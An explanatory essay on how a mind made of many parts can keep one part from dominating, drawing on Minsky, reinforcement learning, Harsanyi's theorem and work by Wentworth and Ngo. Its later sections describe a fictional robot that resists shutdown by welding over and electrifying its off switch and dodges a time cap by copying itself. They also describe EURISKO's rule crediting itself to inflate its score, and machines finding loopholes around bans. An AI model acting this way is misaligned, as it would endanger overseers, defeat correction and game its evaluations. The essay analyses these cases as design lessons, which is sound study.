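# How a mind made of many parts can keep any one part from taking control

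## What does it mean for one part of a mind to have too much control?

Many theories in psychology and artificial intelligence treat a mind as a collection of parts, each with its own aim. Hunger leads a person to eat, tiredness to sleep, and ambition to work. A composite agent is a person, animal or machine whose behaviour results from several such parts acting through one body or one output. The parts also share limited time and attention, so whatever one part uses is unavailable to the others. A part that kept permanent control of the body would stop the others from achieving their aims and would often defeat its own. For example, someone who does nothing but work eventually collapses and can no longer work.

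### Minsky's society of agents

The best-known picture of a mind made of many parts comes from *The Society of Mind* (1986) by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) traces the idea to a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the late 1960s. The robot was meant to copy structures of children's building blocks, using a camera and a mechanical hand. No single method was enough to make it see. It could rarely work out a block's shape from vision alone, so it also needed knowledge of which shapes to expect, and its makers eventually wrote hundreds of small programs for it. Minsky came to think that human minds must also be made of many small parts.

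Minsky called the little processes agents. The book's *Glossary and Bibliography* defines an agent as any part or process of the mind that is simple enough to understand by itself, and an agency as a group of such parts considered only in terms of what it can do as a unit. In the *Prologue*, some agents keep hold of a cup of tea while others keep the tea from spilling. In *The World of Blocks*, a child's tower is built by an agency named Builder, which switches on other agents that find a block, grasp it and put it on top. Seen from outside, Builder has the skill of building towers, but it consists only of switches that turn each other on and off, none of which contains any knowledge of towers.

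Children also like to knock towers down, so in *Conflict* Minsky gives the child a second agency, Wrecker. Builder and Wrecker both work under Play-with-Blocks, which competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. All of these sit under Play, which competes with Eat and Sleep. When the tower is high enough for Wrecker but still too low for Builder, the two conflict. In Minsky's account, while the conflict lasts it weakens Play-with-Blocks, which is then less able to hold off its competitors. If the conflict goes on, it also weakens Play, and Eat or Sleep may take control.

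Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise. Nygren's *Glossary of Terms* defines it, in wording taken from Minsky's book, as the principle that the longer a conflict lasts among an agent's subordinates, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors, until other agents take control and the conflicting ones drop out. In the book's own glossary, Minsky phrases it more as advice, saying that when two agencies conflict, it may be better to ignore both and give control to an independent one. Both versions rest on the idea that low-level agents are too simple to negotiate and could paralyse each other indefinitely if nothing intervened. An agency that loses control can keep working, as when a child goes to bed but continues building in its head.

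The principle of noncompromise weakens an agency only when there is conflict inside it, so it does nothing to limit an agency without internal conflict. In Minsky's account, a different mechanism ends a child's happy play. Hunger and sleepiness grow the longer they go unmet, so they must eventually interrupt the game. If some part of the mind could keep those signals from growing or from affecting behaviour, noncompromise would not stop it.

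All of this is theory. Minsky argued from everyday examples and his experience with programs, and seventeen years after the book came out, Singh noted that few people had tried to implement much of it.

### Brian's question

Minsky put the problem of balance most directly in fiction. He and the science-fiction writer Harry Harrison wrote *The Turing Option*, a novel about a programmer, Brian Delaney, who builds a robot with a humanlike mind. In two chapters by Minsky (1992) that were left out of the book, the robot, Robin, has a series of breakdowns and becomes afraid of changing its own goals. Brian consults a psychiatrist, who tells him that some people drift from fad to fad, others hold to one goal no matter what and become fanatics or visionaries, and most somehow stay in between. Brian wants Robin to stay in between too, and asks how things can stay in balance "so that no single agent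 gets too much control". Whatever constraint he installs, Robin either finds a way to change it or deletes all ability to change.

This scene is a good statement of the problem, though not evidence about real robots, partly because the psychiatrist names two ways to fail. The drifter's parts have too little control over the body, and the fanatic's ruling part has too much. A cure for fanaticism does little good if it turns people into drifters. Minsky had already written, in *The Conservative Self*, that one function of a self is to keep people from changing too fast to finish anything.

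### Leading and dominating

An animal with one body can walk in only one direction at a time, so some part of its mind has to be in charge at any moment. An engineer designing an artificial animal could give each need its own specialist, with its own sensors and limbs, but as Minsky points out in *Mental Proto-Specialists*, the result would be a creature with a dozen sets of heads, hands and feet.

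In *Cross-Exclusion*, Minsky imagines an animal that is very hungry and very thirsty, and whose most urgent need always takes control. Hunger is slightly more urgent, so the animal treks to the North Plain for food. After one bite, thirst is more urgent, so it makes the long journey to South Lake. After one sip, hunger takes over again. The animal goes back and forth, getting hungrier and thirstier. One remedy is to compare its needs less often, but then it would be slow to react in an emergency. Minsky's other remedy is cross-exclusion, in which every agent in a group inhibits all the others. A small lead then grows rapidly, because each competitor becomes less able to inhibit the leader as it weakens. Soon the strongest agent has shut out the rest, and it stays in control until some strong outside influence changes the situation.

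That wiring would let the animal finish its meal, but it could also keep an agent in control long after the reason for that control had gone.

One part of a mind can override all the others without having too much control. Fear should take over when a car is coming, even in the middle of a conversation, because there is no time to consult the other parts. Minsky (2005), in *The Self*, a draft chapter of his book *The Emotion Machine*, lists impending collision among the alarms that can interrupt higher-level thinking, along with loud noises, loss of balance and the sight of a snake. Fear has too much control when the car has passed and nothing can stop the fear, so that the person will not cross that street again, and later will not go out.

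Minsky's own example of something useful taking too much control is pain. In *Pain and Pleasure Simplified* he argues that pain helps animals survive because it pushes their other goals aside, but that this does harm when removing the source of the pain takes a complicated plan. In *Prolonged Pain leads to Cascades*, a section of *The Emotion Machine*, he describes a woman named Joan who has hurt her knee and has a report to finish. The pain drives the report out of her mind, as it should. But when she gets up to fetch a pill, a stab of pain makes her sit down again, so the pain now keeps her from relieving it. If pain persists after she has done all she can, Minsky writes, it may keep the mental resources it has taken and go on to take more. He concedes that such cascades would be hard to demonstrate with the brain scanners of the day. In the meantime, he offers as evidence the range of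 things that sufferers complain of, which fits his account but would fit others too.

One part of a mind dominates when it persistently makes most decisions or uses most resources, and the other parts cannot correct it. A part is only leading if its control ends when the reason for it ends or when another need becomes more pressing.

### Rewards, Q-values and the decision rule

Minsky mostly treats an agent as either on or off, but measuring control requires numbers. The usual ones come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. A reward is a number the program receives after it acts, with higher meaning better. A Q-value is the program's estimate of the total future reward it will get after taking a given action in a given situation. For example, the reward for eating a third slice of cake may be high, but its Q-value also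 accounts for the stomach ache that follows.

In a composite agent, each learning part can have its own rewards and Q-values. When the parts favor different actions, a decision rule determines which action the agent takes. The rule might select the action with the highest single Q-value from any part, or add up the parts' Q-values for each action and select the highest total. It might also use an arbiter, a separate component that selects which part controls the agent at each moment.

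Take an invented person with three parts, Hunger, Sleep and Work, at eleven o'clock at night. These are the parts' Q-values for the available actions:

| | Eat | Go to bed | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sleep | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Work | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 8 | 11 | 7 |

If the rule is to add the parts' numbers, the person goes to bed. Multiplying all of Work's numbers by ten changes the totals to 26, 38 and 61, and the person stays at the desk instead. The night is the same, and Work still ranks the actions in the same order. Only its reward scale has changed, meaning the units that measure how much it wants something, and nothing guarantees that different parts use comparable units.

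### Four signs of dominance

Four measurements, none of them Minsky's, help to tell whether one part dominates:

- Share of decisions won. Among the occasions when the parts favour different actions, how often does the action this part favours win?
- Share of time or computation used. How much of the day, or of the available thinking, goes to this part's purposes?
- Effect of removal. If one switches the part off and runs the same day again, how much of the behaviour changes?
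- Power over the decision rule. Which settings of the rule can the part change without the others?

Here is the same invented person on an ordinary day and on a day when Work has taken over. The rule multiplies each part's Q-values by a weight, then adds them. Each of the three parts has its own weight, and on an ordinary day every weight is 1. If Work alone decided, the person would still get three hours of sleep and one hour for food, because someone who faints can't work.

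| | Ordinary day | Day under Work |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that Work wins | 5 of 10 | 20 of 20 |
| Hours spent working / sleeping / eating | 12 / 8 / 4 | 20 / 3 / 1 |
| Hours that change without Work / Sleep / Hunger | 12 / 5 / 3 | 20 / 0 / 0 |
| Weights that Work can change | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The number of decisions that one part of a mind wins is easy to count, but by itself it is a weak measure of that part's control. The drive to sleep may win a single conflict in the evening and then keep the body at rest for eight hours. Counting hours instead can overstate a part's control. A koala spends most of its life asleep, but nobody concludes from this that its drive to sleep has too much control.

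The removal figures are more informative. On the bad day, Sleep and Hunger have no influence. The person still sleeps for three hours and eats for one, but those are exactly the hours Work would have allowed anyway, and switching off the other two parts changes nothing. On the ordinary day, the person would sleep five hours less without Sleep and spend three hours less on food without Hunger. The test needs a fair sample of days, though, because removing the fear of cars, for example, changes nothing on a day at home. It can also miss the influence of two parts with the same aim, because when one is removed the other does its job.

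Power over the rule matters most for whether the situation can correct itself. In the example at eleven at night, if a deadline raises Work's Q-value for working from 6 to 16, the totals become 8 for eating, 11 for bed and 17 for work, so the person works. If Sleep's Q-value for going to bed then rises by 2 with every hour awake and all the other numbers stay the same, bed and work are tied at 17 after three hours. At three in the morning bed leads by 19 to 17, and the person goes to bed without any change to the rule.

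Now suppose Work can change the weights and cuts Sleep's from 1 to 0.2. The total for bed starts at 5.4 and rises by only 0.4 an hour, so it takes more than 29 hours to overtake the total for work. With a weight of zero, it stays at 4 forever. Work wins every decision between eleven and two in both the deadline and the takeover, so someone watching only those hours couldn't tell them apart. They differ in whether a growing need can still change the outcome.

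Multiplying Work's own numbers by ten, as in the earlier example, has the same effect as giving Work a weight of ten. A part that can scale up its own numbers therefore has power over the rule even if it cannot change any settings, and counting the weights it can edit would not reveal that power.

These measurements don't give a threshold for too much control. A part with 60 per cent of the hours may be harmless, while one with only 10 per cent is a concern if it can influence the weights.

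### When to call a part an agent

Names like Hunger and Work can lead readers to mistake agents for little people with plans. A small person inside the head is called a homunculus, and its behaviour would need explaining too. Minsky made it a rule to check at every step that none of his agents was itself intelligent. Otherwise, he wrote, the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside.

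It is still useful to talk about parts of a mind as agents. Minsky compares this to driving. A driver treats the steering wheel as a thing that changes the car's direction, and she might crash if she thought through the shaft, the gear and the rod at every bend. A mechanic needs those details when the steering fails. By the same standard, it makes sense to call a part an agent when its aim predicts behaviour better than a description of its machinery would. For example, the aim of getting food helps predict that a hungry person who finds the kitchen locked will head for the corner shop. Under the glossary's definition, a part has a goal only in the modest sense that it contains a representation of some state of affairs and its actions tend to bring the present situation closer to that state.

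This way of talking misleads when it assumes that parts of a mind have human abilities. Singh warns that individual people are general-purpose, whereas Minsky's agents are quite specialised. Minsky objects to comparing a mind to a company for a similar reason. An employee might learn almost any new job, but most parts of a brain cannot, and a brain cannot hire new workers.

It can also mislead about motive. An agent that locks out its rivals by cross-exclusion has no ambition. It had a slight lead, which grew because the agents are wired to suppress one another. The remedy is a reset, as with a stuck switch. Guards and secrecy might be sensible against a schemer, but they would not help here.

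Larger parts are a harder case, because some of them might try to take over and keep control. Minsky gives the example of "sub-personalities", such as a person's business self and social self. He also allows that in a real child, the agencies for building and wrecking might become versatile enough to bargain, for example by agreeing to add one more block now in return for a louder crash later. A learning part with Q-values falls somewhere between a simple switch and a part that schemes, and it can learn to weaken another part without any concept of power. If Work can lower Sleep's weight, and more reward follows whenever it does, then Work's Q-value for that action goes up and Work will take it again.

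## Why keep several parts instead of one ruling goal?

If parts of a mind can learn to tamper with one another's weights, a designer could avoid the problem by combining Hunger, Sleep and Work into a single goal at the start. The machine would pursue only that goal, and would have no separate parts that could take over. The usual argument that a rational mind should work this way comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who was writing about groups of people.

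### Harsanyi's theorem

A utility function gives every outcome a number. An agent with a utility function ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give three conditions for Harsanyi's theorem:

1. Each member of the group ranks gambles by expected utility.
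2. The group as a whole also ranks gambles by expected utility, using numbers of its own.
3. If two gambles have the same expected utility for every member, they have the same expected utility for the group.

Under these conditions the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, give or take a constant:

U(group) = c + w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ

The third condition makes the group's utility depend only on the members' expected utilities. A coin toss between two options gives each member the average of the two options' utilities, and the second condition requires the same for the group. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for every possible gamble.

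Harsanyi published the theorem in 1955 and used it to defend utilitarian ethics, as d'Aspremont and Mongin note in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*. It applies just as well to the drives of one person. It can give a designer a reason to add up Sleep's numbers and Work's, but it doesn't set their weights, which decided the outcome in the example of the person at eleven at night. The weights can even be negative unless one adds the condition that the group prefers whatever all its members prefer. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what philosophers call the standard objection, that the numbers may have no connection to anyone's well-being.

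### The same result for learning machines

Skalse and Abate proved a version for reinforcement learning. In their setting, a program receives several rewards at once, and a rule ranks its possible policies. A policy specifies what to do in every situation. They showed that a single reward, depending only on the present situation and action, can reproduce the rule's ranking of all policies only if the rule ranks them by a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

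That excludes many rules that someone worried about dominance might want, such as judging each policy by how the worst-off part fares, or working as much as possible while keeping sleep above some minimum. Except in trivial cases, no single reward of this kind can express either rule. Under a weighted sum, a large enough gain for Work can always make up for a loss to Sleep, so the sum can't guarantee a minimum amount of sleep.

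The result is about rankings of policies, though. If a designer already knows the ideal behaviour, and that behaviour is a fixed response to each situation, a single reward can make it optimal. Skalse and Abate care about the whole ranking because programs in complicated environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones well.

Merging also runs into trouble when the parts discount the future at different rates. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day, and its value halves with each day of delay. Work is worth 0.3, and loses only a tenth of its value per day. Adding the two gives these totals:

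| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the next day the agent does the same calculation and plays again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst plan in the table. Pitis proved, under two mild technical assumptions, that if the parts' discount rates can differ, no merged preference can both meet Harsanyi's conditions and keep the agent to its plans. His remedy is to let the reward depend on what the agent has already done, which adds one parameter for each goal. The parts can still be merged, but the merged agent has to keep some record of its separate parts.

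### Passing up sure gains

Harsanyi's first two conditions require, among other things, complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. The standard defence is that an agent without complete preferences can do worse than it needed to, whatever happens. Gustafsson (2022) defends completeness this way in *Money-Pump Arguments*, along with two other axioms of expected utility. The name comes from an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A trader can keep offering it the option it prefers to the one it holds, charging a small fee for each swap, until its money is gone.

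Divided minds face a milder problem. Suppose a person has a concert ticket. One part of her prefers the concert, another prefers a lecture on the same evening, and she swaps tickets only if both parts agree. A stranger offers her a lecture ticket and ten pounds for her concert ticket, and would then swap back and give her another ten pounds. The two swaps would leave her with her original ticket and twenty pounds. The part that prefers the concert blocks the first swap, so she keeps her ticket but misses a sure gain. Someone with a single goal who rated the two evenings about equally would have made both swaps.

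### A committee in which everyone has a veto

In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth (2019) argued that incomplete preferences are reasonable and that the natural way to describe them is as a committee. In his example, an agent choosing pizza prefers any topping to plain cheese, and prefers pepperoni and mushroom together to either alone. If it has only one of the two, it won't trade it for the other.

That is different from indifference, because an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free. One could write down a utility function with pepperoni at 1 and mushroom at 2, but this would invent a preference that the agent doesn't have. Its preferences contain no circle, however, so a trader cannot pump it for money. A committee of two describes it exactly, if the committee accepts a swap only when neither member loses by it:

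| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Neither member loses any points in a move from cheese to pepperoni, so the committee accepts it. The first member would lose a point in a move from pepperoni to mushroom, and the second would lose a point in the move back, so the committee refuses both. Wentworth claims more generally that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options. The order dimension of the preferences is the smallest number of members needed to represent them.

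Wentworth's main real-world case is a financial market. Traders swap only when neither side loses, and the market's overall preferences depend on which traders have become rich over time. Two markets with identical prices can therefore behave differently later. People's choices also depend on their history, so he suggested that a committee might describe a person better than a single utility function. The argument is only about how to describe choices. A committee can reproduce the pizza agent's choices whether or not anything in the agent's head corresponds to the committee's two members.

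A veto helps with balance because no part can gain by making another worse off. But it also protects whatever is already going on. At eleven at night, Work rated working at 6 and bed at 3, while Sleep rated bed at 7 and working at 0. If both have a veto, the person stays wherever they already are, at the desk or in bed. A part that was in control when the vetoes began would keep that control until its own ratings changed.

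### The reply: the parts should sign a contract

Four years later, another researcher's argument persuaded Wentworth to change his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that members of such a committee can usually do better by giving up some of their vetoes.

John Wentworth and David Lorell imagine sharing a pizza and getting three random offers to change the topping. Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. Both would rather have pepperoni than mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because Wentworth blocks any change from mushroom to anchovy and Lorell blocks any change from anchovy to pepperoni.

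Under the contract, each sometimes gives up the veto that is in the other's way. They choose the probabilities so that anchovy turns up exactly as often as before. To put numbers on this, suppose they start with cheese and each offer is equally likely to be any of the other four toppings. John always gives up his veto, and a single random draw at the signing makes David give up his with probability two-thirds. Out of 64 evenings, on average:

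| Final topping | David's utility | John's utility | Evenings with vetoes | Evenings with contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

Three mushroom evenings become pepperoni evenings, and nothing else changes. Average utility rises from 3.23 to 3.28 for both of them.

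Wentworth and Lorell argue that a gain of this kind exists whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. Such an agent has a reason to keep signing contracts until the gaps are gone, and by then it acts as a single utility maximiser. Preferences without that pattern already amount to a utility function with ties. The 2019 pizza agent has preferences like this, because its only gap is between pepperoni and mushroom, so the contract argument gives it no reason to change.

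The argument depends on strong assumptions about David and John's contract. They must expect the same offers, or they may find no probabilities that suit them both. They must be able to write any contract they like, and their bargaining must not break down. They must also look ahead when they sign but, oddly, not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell raise these problems themselves and present the argument as a sketch for others to make rigorous.

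The hardest requirement to meet inside a mind is that the contract must be binding. Once mushroom has been swapped for anchovy, David has his favorite of the three and would benefit from taking back his veto. The parts of a mind generally have no courts to enforce the contract, as people do. Minsky thought his low-level agents were too simple even to negotiate.

Other critics deny that incomplete preferences were the problem. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that the famous theorems about expected utility don't show that every agent that doesn't maximize it will make choices that leave it worse off. The best-known theorem assumes completeness. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proposes a rule by which an agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps, and derives conditions under which it never accepts a sure loss or passes up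 a sure gain. If the woman with the concert ticket knows that both swaps are coming, she can use such a rule to compare the ticket alone with the ticket and twenty pounds, and neither part has reason to object to her choosing the ticket and the money.

This seems right when the agent can foresee the offers. If it can't, the designer or evolutionary process that shaped it might still have done better by giving it complete preferences.

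### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubts that merging is ideal even for parts that could do it. In 2025 he gave the example of Alice and Bob, who each value cake in strict proportion to the amount they get. Suppose they merge into one agent that maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities. If Alice's weight is higher, she gets every cake, and if Bob's is higher, he does. If the weights are equal, the agent doesn't care who gets the cakes, so even a tiny difference in cost means they all go to whoever is cheaper to supply. The merged agent also can't value a fair coin toss for its own sake, because under expected utility a toss is never better than the better of its two outcomes.

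A commenter replied that Alice and Bob should be happy with this. Suppose they have ten dollars, and a cake will cost one of them one dollar and the other two, but neither yet knows which. If they split the money evenly, each expects 3.75 cakes. If all of it goes to whoever gets the lower price, each expects five, although one of them will end up with none. The commenter added that this extreme result comes from assuming that every cake is worth the same. If each extra cake is worth less than the one before, maximizing a weighted sum will normally divide the cakes between them.

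The second point matters a lot for drives like hunger and sleep, where the first mouthfuls or hours do the most good. Ngo mainly addressed the first point. Such a deal gives both sides a reason to misstate what they would lose while they bargain, and gives the loser a reason to break the deal afterwards. He takes these problems as a sign that the theory of the single maximiser is missing something, while his opponents treat them as practical difficulties.

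Ngo had set out the alternative in *Coalitional agency* (2024). It treats an agent's goals as parts that understand their situation and bargain over how the agent develops, so that even a simple early goal can keep some influence over a much cleverer later self. Ngo acknowledges that it is speculative to credit the parts of an AI with such awareness, and that nothing outside the agent enforces their agreements. He tentatively suggests that the agreements could hold anyway, because a self that breaks its predecessors' promises has little reason to expect its successors to keep its own.

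By 2025 he had a rough design in which the parts settle different questions in different ways:

- The parts bet on what will happen in a prediction market, where those that predict well profit.
- They bid in auctions for the right to carry out a plan and collect its reward, so a sensible part never bids more than it expects to earn.
- They vote on values, because no later observation can show that a value was correct.

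The voting method Ngo favours picks each part's first choice with a probability equal to its share of the vote. This gives parts with different favourites a reason to move their votes to a compromise. Standard bargaining theory, such as Nash's rule of maximising the product of everyone's gains, would guide the choice among possible designs. Ngo calls all of this vague and tentative.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) gives a mathematical model of when parts gain from joining a whole. It treats each part as a set of probabilities over outcomes, with higher probabilities for the outcomes the part wants more. A part's score for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, and the part gains if its expected score is higher under the whole's probabilities than under its own. The paper proves that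 the parts can never all gain if there are only two possible outcomes, or if the whole simply averages their probabilities. With three or more outcomes, they can all gain if the whole multiplies their probabilities together, each raised to the power of its part's weight, and rescales the result.

Suppose two parts both give the same favourite outcome a 96 per cent probability. One splits the rest 3 to 1 between two other outcomes, and the other splits it 1 to 3. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights raises the favourite to about 96.5 per cent and leaves about 1.7 per cent for each of the others. Both parts gain slightly because their disagreements partly cancel while their agreement doesn't, whereas both would lose under a plain average.

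Two further results are less encouraging for coalitions. For some sets of parts, no choice of positive weights makes every part better off. A part can also gain from joining a coalition while smaller parts inside it lose. These are theorems about probabilities, and Lee and colleagues note that the parts need not match anything identifiable inside a real network.

### Conflicting goals within one AI

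A more practical reason for keeping several parts, from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, is that a single reward can't teach everything. A young bird has to learn to sing well, so good singing should be rewarding. But it also has to decide how much to practise, and it needs more practice the worse it sings, so one signal can't do both jobs. Byrnes points to evidence that birds' brains solve this by sending different signals to different areas.

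A single reward could also corrupt perception. Byrnes imagines a camper who wakes to find a huge spider running towards him. If the unpleasant signal retrained his whole brain to make such signals rarer, he might get worse at recognising spiders. A brain therefore needs some parts that learn to be accurate even when the truth is unwelcome. By the same logic, Byrnes would train the part of an AI that makes plans separately from the part that chooses what to tell people. Otherwise, an AI that was too keen on inventing a better solar panel might choose its words to manipulate people.

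He accepts that parts with different training may try to deceive or hack one another. But he doubts that designers can avoid this by building a unified machine, because an AI still learning about a complicated world will pick up partial, inconsistent desires, much as it picks up partial, inconsistent beliefs. One critic replied that evolution could tune the balance between signals on millions of birds, and that a balance tuned for one environment tends to fail when the environment or the mind changes. This is a serious objection for a machine that can modify itself. Neither side offered experiments on AI systems.

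### Are the parts agents at all?

Using contracts, coalitions and votes assumes that the parts are capable of using them. The essay *The cosmopolitan-Leviathan enthymeme* challenges that assumption. It criticizes the idea that a strong mind will naturally be a growing coalition whose members trade knowledge and join forces to stop any one goal from taking control. For this to work, each goal must be able to negotiate, make credible threats, notice a takeover and help to stop it. It must also be separate enough from the others to have something to lose. These are a person's abilities, so the idea brings back the little people whom Minsky tried to keep out of his theory.

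The essay then argues that if the parts really are that capable, an existing part could learn what a newcomer knows and would have no need to share power with it. If they are much less capable, they can't bargain, and some other mechanism must explain whatever balance the mind has. Parts of middling ability might avoid both problems, but someone would have to show that they exist. The essay grants that people do form coalitions of this kind, but attributes this to the size of the skull, which keeps any one person from becoming clever enough to do without the others.

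Another sceptic, replying to a proposal for a general theory of agents made of agents, remarked that the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. They expected AI systems built on language models to have separate components with different abilities, few of which would behave much like agents.

### Facts and ideals

Some of these disputes are about facts. Researchers could test whether any component of a brain or a trained network can keep an agreement, and whether training tends to fill the gaps in an agent's preferences. Wentworth has predicted that a complete map of a human brain would reveal several optimisers negotiating rather than one. The shape of the drives is also a factual matter, and it determines whether a weighted sum would divide a person's day among them or give it all to Work.

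People can disagree about whether rationality requires complete preferences, or whether Bob, who accepted a good gamble and lost, still has some claim to cake. These are disagreements about ideals, so no brain scan could settle them. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle them either, because anyone who dislikes its conclusion can reject one of its conditions. A person who thinks every drive should have a guaranteed minimum, however much the others would gain without it, already rejects one of them.

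## Why do simple limits fail?

The obvious way to stop one part of a mind from taking over is to add a rule that caps each part's time, forbids harmful actions, or protects important tasks from interruption. In Minsky's unpublished chapters about the robot Robin, the programmer Brian tries one such rule after another, and nearly all of them backfire. The chapters are fiction and Minsky chose what would go wrong, so Robin's breakdowns prove nothing about real machines. They are useful as a thought experiment because a reader can check whether each failure follows from the rule itself or only from a careless version of it.

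Robin has an A-brain, which deals with the world, and a B-brain, which watches and adjusts the A-brain. Minsky proposed the same arrangement for real machines, as *Negative Expertise* (Minsky, 1994) explains. He thought a B-brain could help without understanding what the A-brain was doing, much as a management consultant can help clients without knowing every detail of their profession.

A visitor named Ben asks for a few sheets of paper, and Robin decides to bring 99, reasoning that four is close to five, five is nearly six, and so on. To prevent such runaway reasoning, Brian's first rule has the B-brain stop the A-brain from doing the same thing twice. Robin then contorts itself as it crosses the room, because it has to find a new way to take every step. Brian next allows repetition as long as it brings Robin closer to its goal. That seems the right repair, although Robin now needs a different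 measure of progress for each kind of task, such as distance for walking and unpainted area for painting a wall.

### The manager that put itself first

Early versions of Robin had fixed priorities, which worked badly in new situations, so Brian added a manager that learns priorities from experience. This manager gives its own work the highest priority, so Robin spends most of its time thinking about priorities. When Robin plays chess with Ben, it makes no move for several minutes because it is studying a position twenty moves ahead in which it has lost both knights and a rook. Another manager has reported that this analysis is making no progress, but the report has such a low priority that Robin ignores it.

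*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a similar case in a real program, which invented its own rules of thumb and scored each one for its worth. One of the first rules it invented soon had almost the highest possible score. Lenat couldn't see what was so good about the rule until he watched it closely and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers.

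In both cases, a part can change the number that decides its own importance. A system can learn priorities without allowing this. The repaired limit lets the manager rank every part except itself, and sets the manager's share of time where the manager can't change it. Lenat did roughly this. His rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard he might add, so he put a small amount of code where they could not modify it.

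The problem with this repair is that the manager's own share is now fixed, and Brian introduced learning because fixed priorities failed in new situations. Robin also needs a guaranteed way for bad news to get through, since the manager that noticed the lack of progress was right. A part in control is a poor judge of whether it should be in control. In *Negative Expertise*, Minsky suggests that extreme pleasure may just mean that one process has seized control and turned off most of the others, which feels good only to the part in charge.

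### Ninety-nine copies

Brian next installs a censor, a component that can block other parts' actions but proposes none itself. The censor stops any high-level agent, including itself, from using more than one per cent of the time. The priority manager then makes 99 copies of itself and gives each copy one per cent. Every copy obeys the rule, but together they leave almost no time for chess.

The essay *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that designers should expect such failures. If a machine searches for the best way to achieve its goal and someone bans that option, the search will often settle on the most similar option the ban doesn't cover. For example, a machine that has to make people happy might give them heroin. If its makers ban heroin, it will probably find another drug or trick that has much the same effect.

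The argument applies only when the machine is searching for whatever works, there are too many similar options to list, and the designer can't specify what a good result is. In noughts and crosses, a ban on playing in the centre works because no other square has the same effect.

A cap on time looks simple because the agents' shares must add up to 100 per cent. Brian capped each agent separately, but he wanted to limit the total time spent setting priorities. The corrected cap applies to that total and counts all copies of an agent together. Someone still has to determine what each agent is doing, because the manager could label its priority-setting as chess.

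*Nearest unblocked strategy* favours listing what a machine may do instead of what it may not. Robin could then run only the agents that Brian had approved. That would stop the copies, but also prevent Robin from building useful agents. Earlier in the story, Robin gets confused by words like "his" and "mine", and recovers by building new managers and a model of how people behave.

### Protecting the chess game

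The B-brain notices that the chess has stopped and installs a new top-level goal: let nothing interfere with the game. Robin then tries to imagine every possible obstacle and a way to overcome each one, so it still doesn't move. When Brian reaches for the shutdown switch, the robot pushes him away with a hand made of thousands of tiny fingers, which cut his arm. His second attempt succeeds only because Robin is so busy writing self-defence programs that its arm moves too slowly to see.

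The goal of protecting the game has no stopping point, because Robin can always imagine another obstacle. It is a careless version of a sensible goal, and a time limit would help. Tournament rules require at least 40 moves an hour, or at most 90 seconds each on average. If only a tenth of that time could go to protecting the game, Robin would have nine seconds per move to worry about interruptions and 81 to play.

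But a budget wouldn't make the switch safe. A robot can't play chess when it is off, so pressing the switch interferes with the game, and Robin could work that out in a moment. The goal has to be repaired so that a person shutting the robot down doesn't count as interference. Brian tries a more general rule instead.

### A plan made of harmless steps

Ben suggests the First Law of Robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which says that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Brian installs a censor that checks each action Robin considers and blocks it if it might hurt someone. When Brian returns from lunch, Robin has welded a metal plate over the shutdown switch. Brian pries it off and is almost electrocuted, because Robin has connected the switch to a high-voltage line. The censor had blocked Robin's first attempt to connect it, so Robin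 welded the plate on before trying again. With the plate in the way, the censor no longer detected that the wiring was dangerous.

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky would call this censor a suppressor, which *Suppressors* describes as an agent that waits until a bad idea occurs and then blocks the action. A censor, in his narrower sense, intercepts the states of mind that usually lead to the idea. This saves time, but *Censors* explains why it can't prevent every mistake. The number of routes to the bad idea that a censor has to recognise grows exponentially with how far back it intervenes. If each state of mind could follow from ten others, a censor working six steps back would have to recognise a million routes. Minsky concludes that a mind also needs a positive plan, and that it must sometimes switch its censors off, because they would reject any rough plan that wasn't guaranteed to work.

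A less demanding approach is to protect certain facts about the world and check every step of a plan against them. Weld and Etzioni (1994) worked out in *The First Law of Robotics* how a planning program could do this. Before the program adds an action to its plan, it compares the action's effects with a list of conditions it must not disturb. If they conflict, it must find a way to avoid the damage or leave the action out. For example, a program that must not destroy files without a backup can free up disk space by copying them to tape before deleting them.

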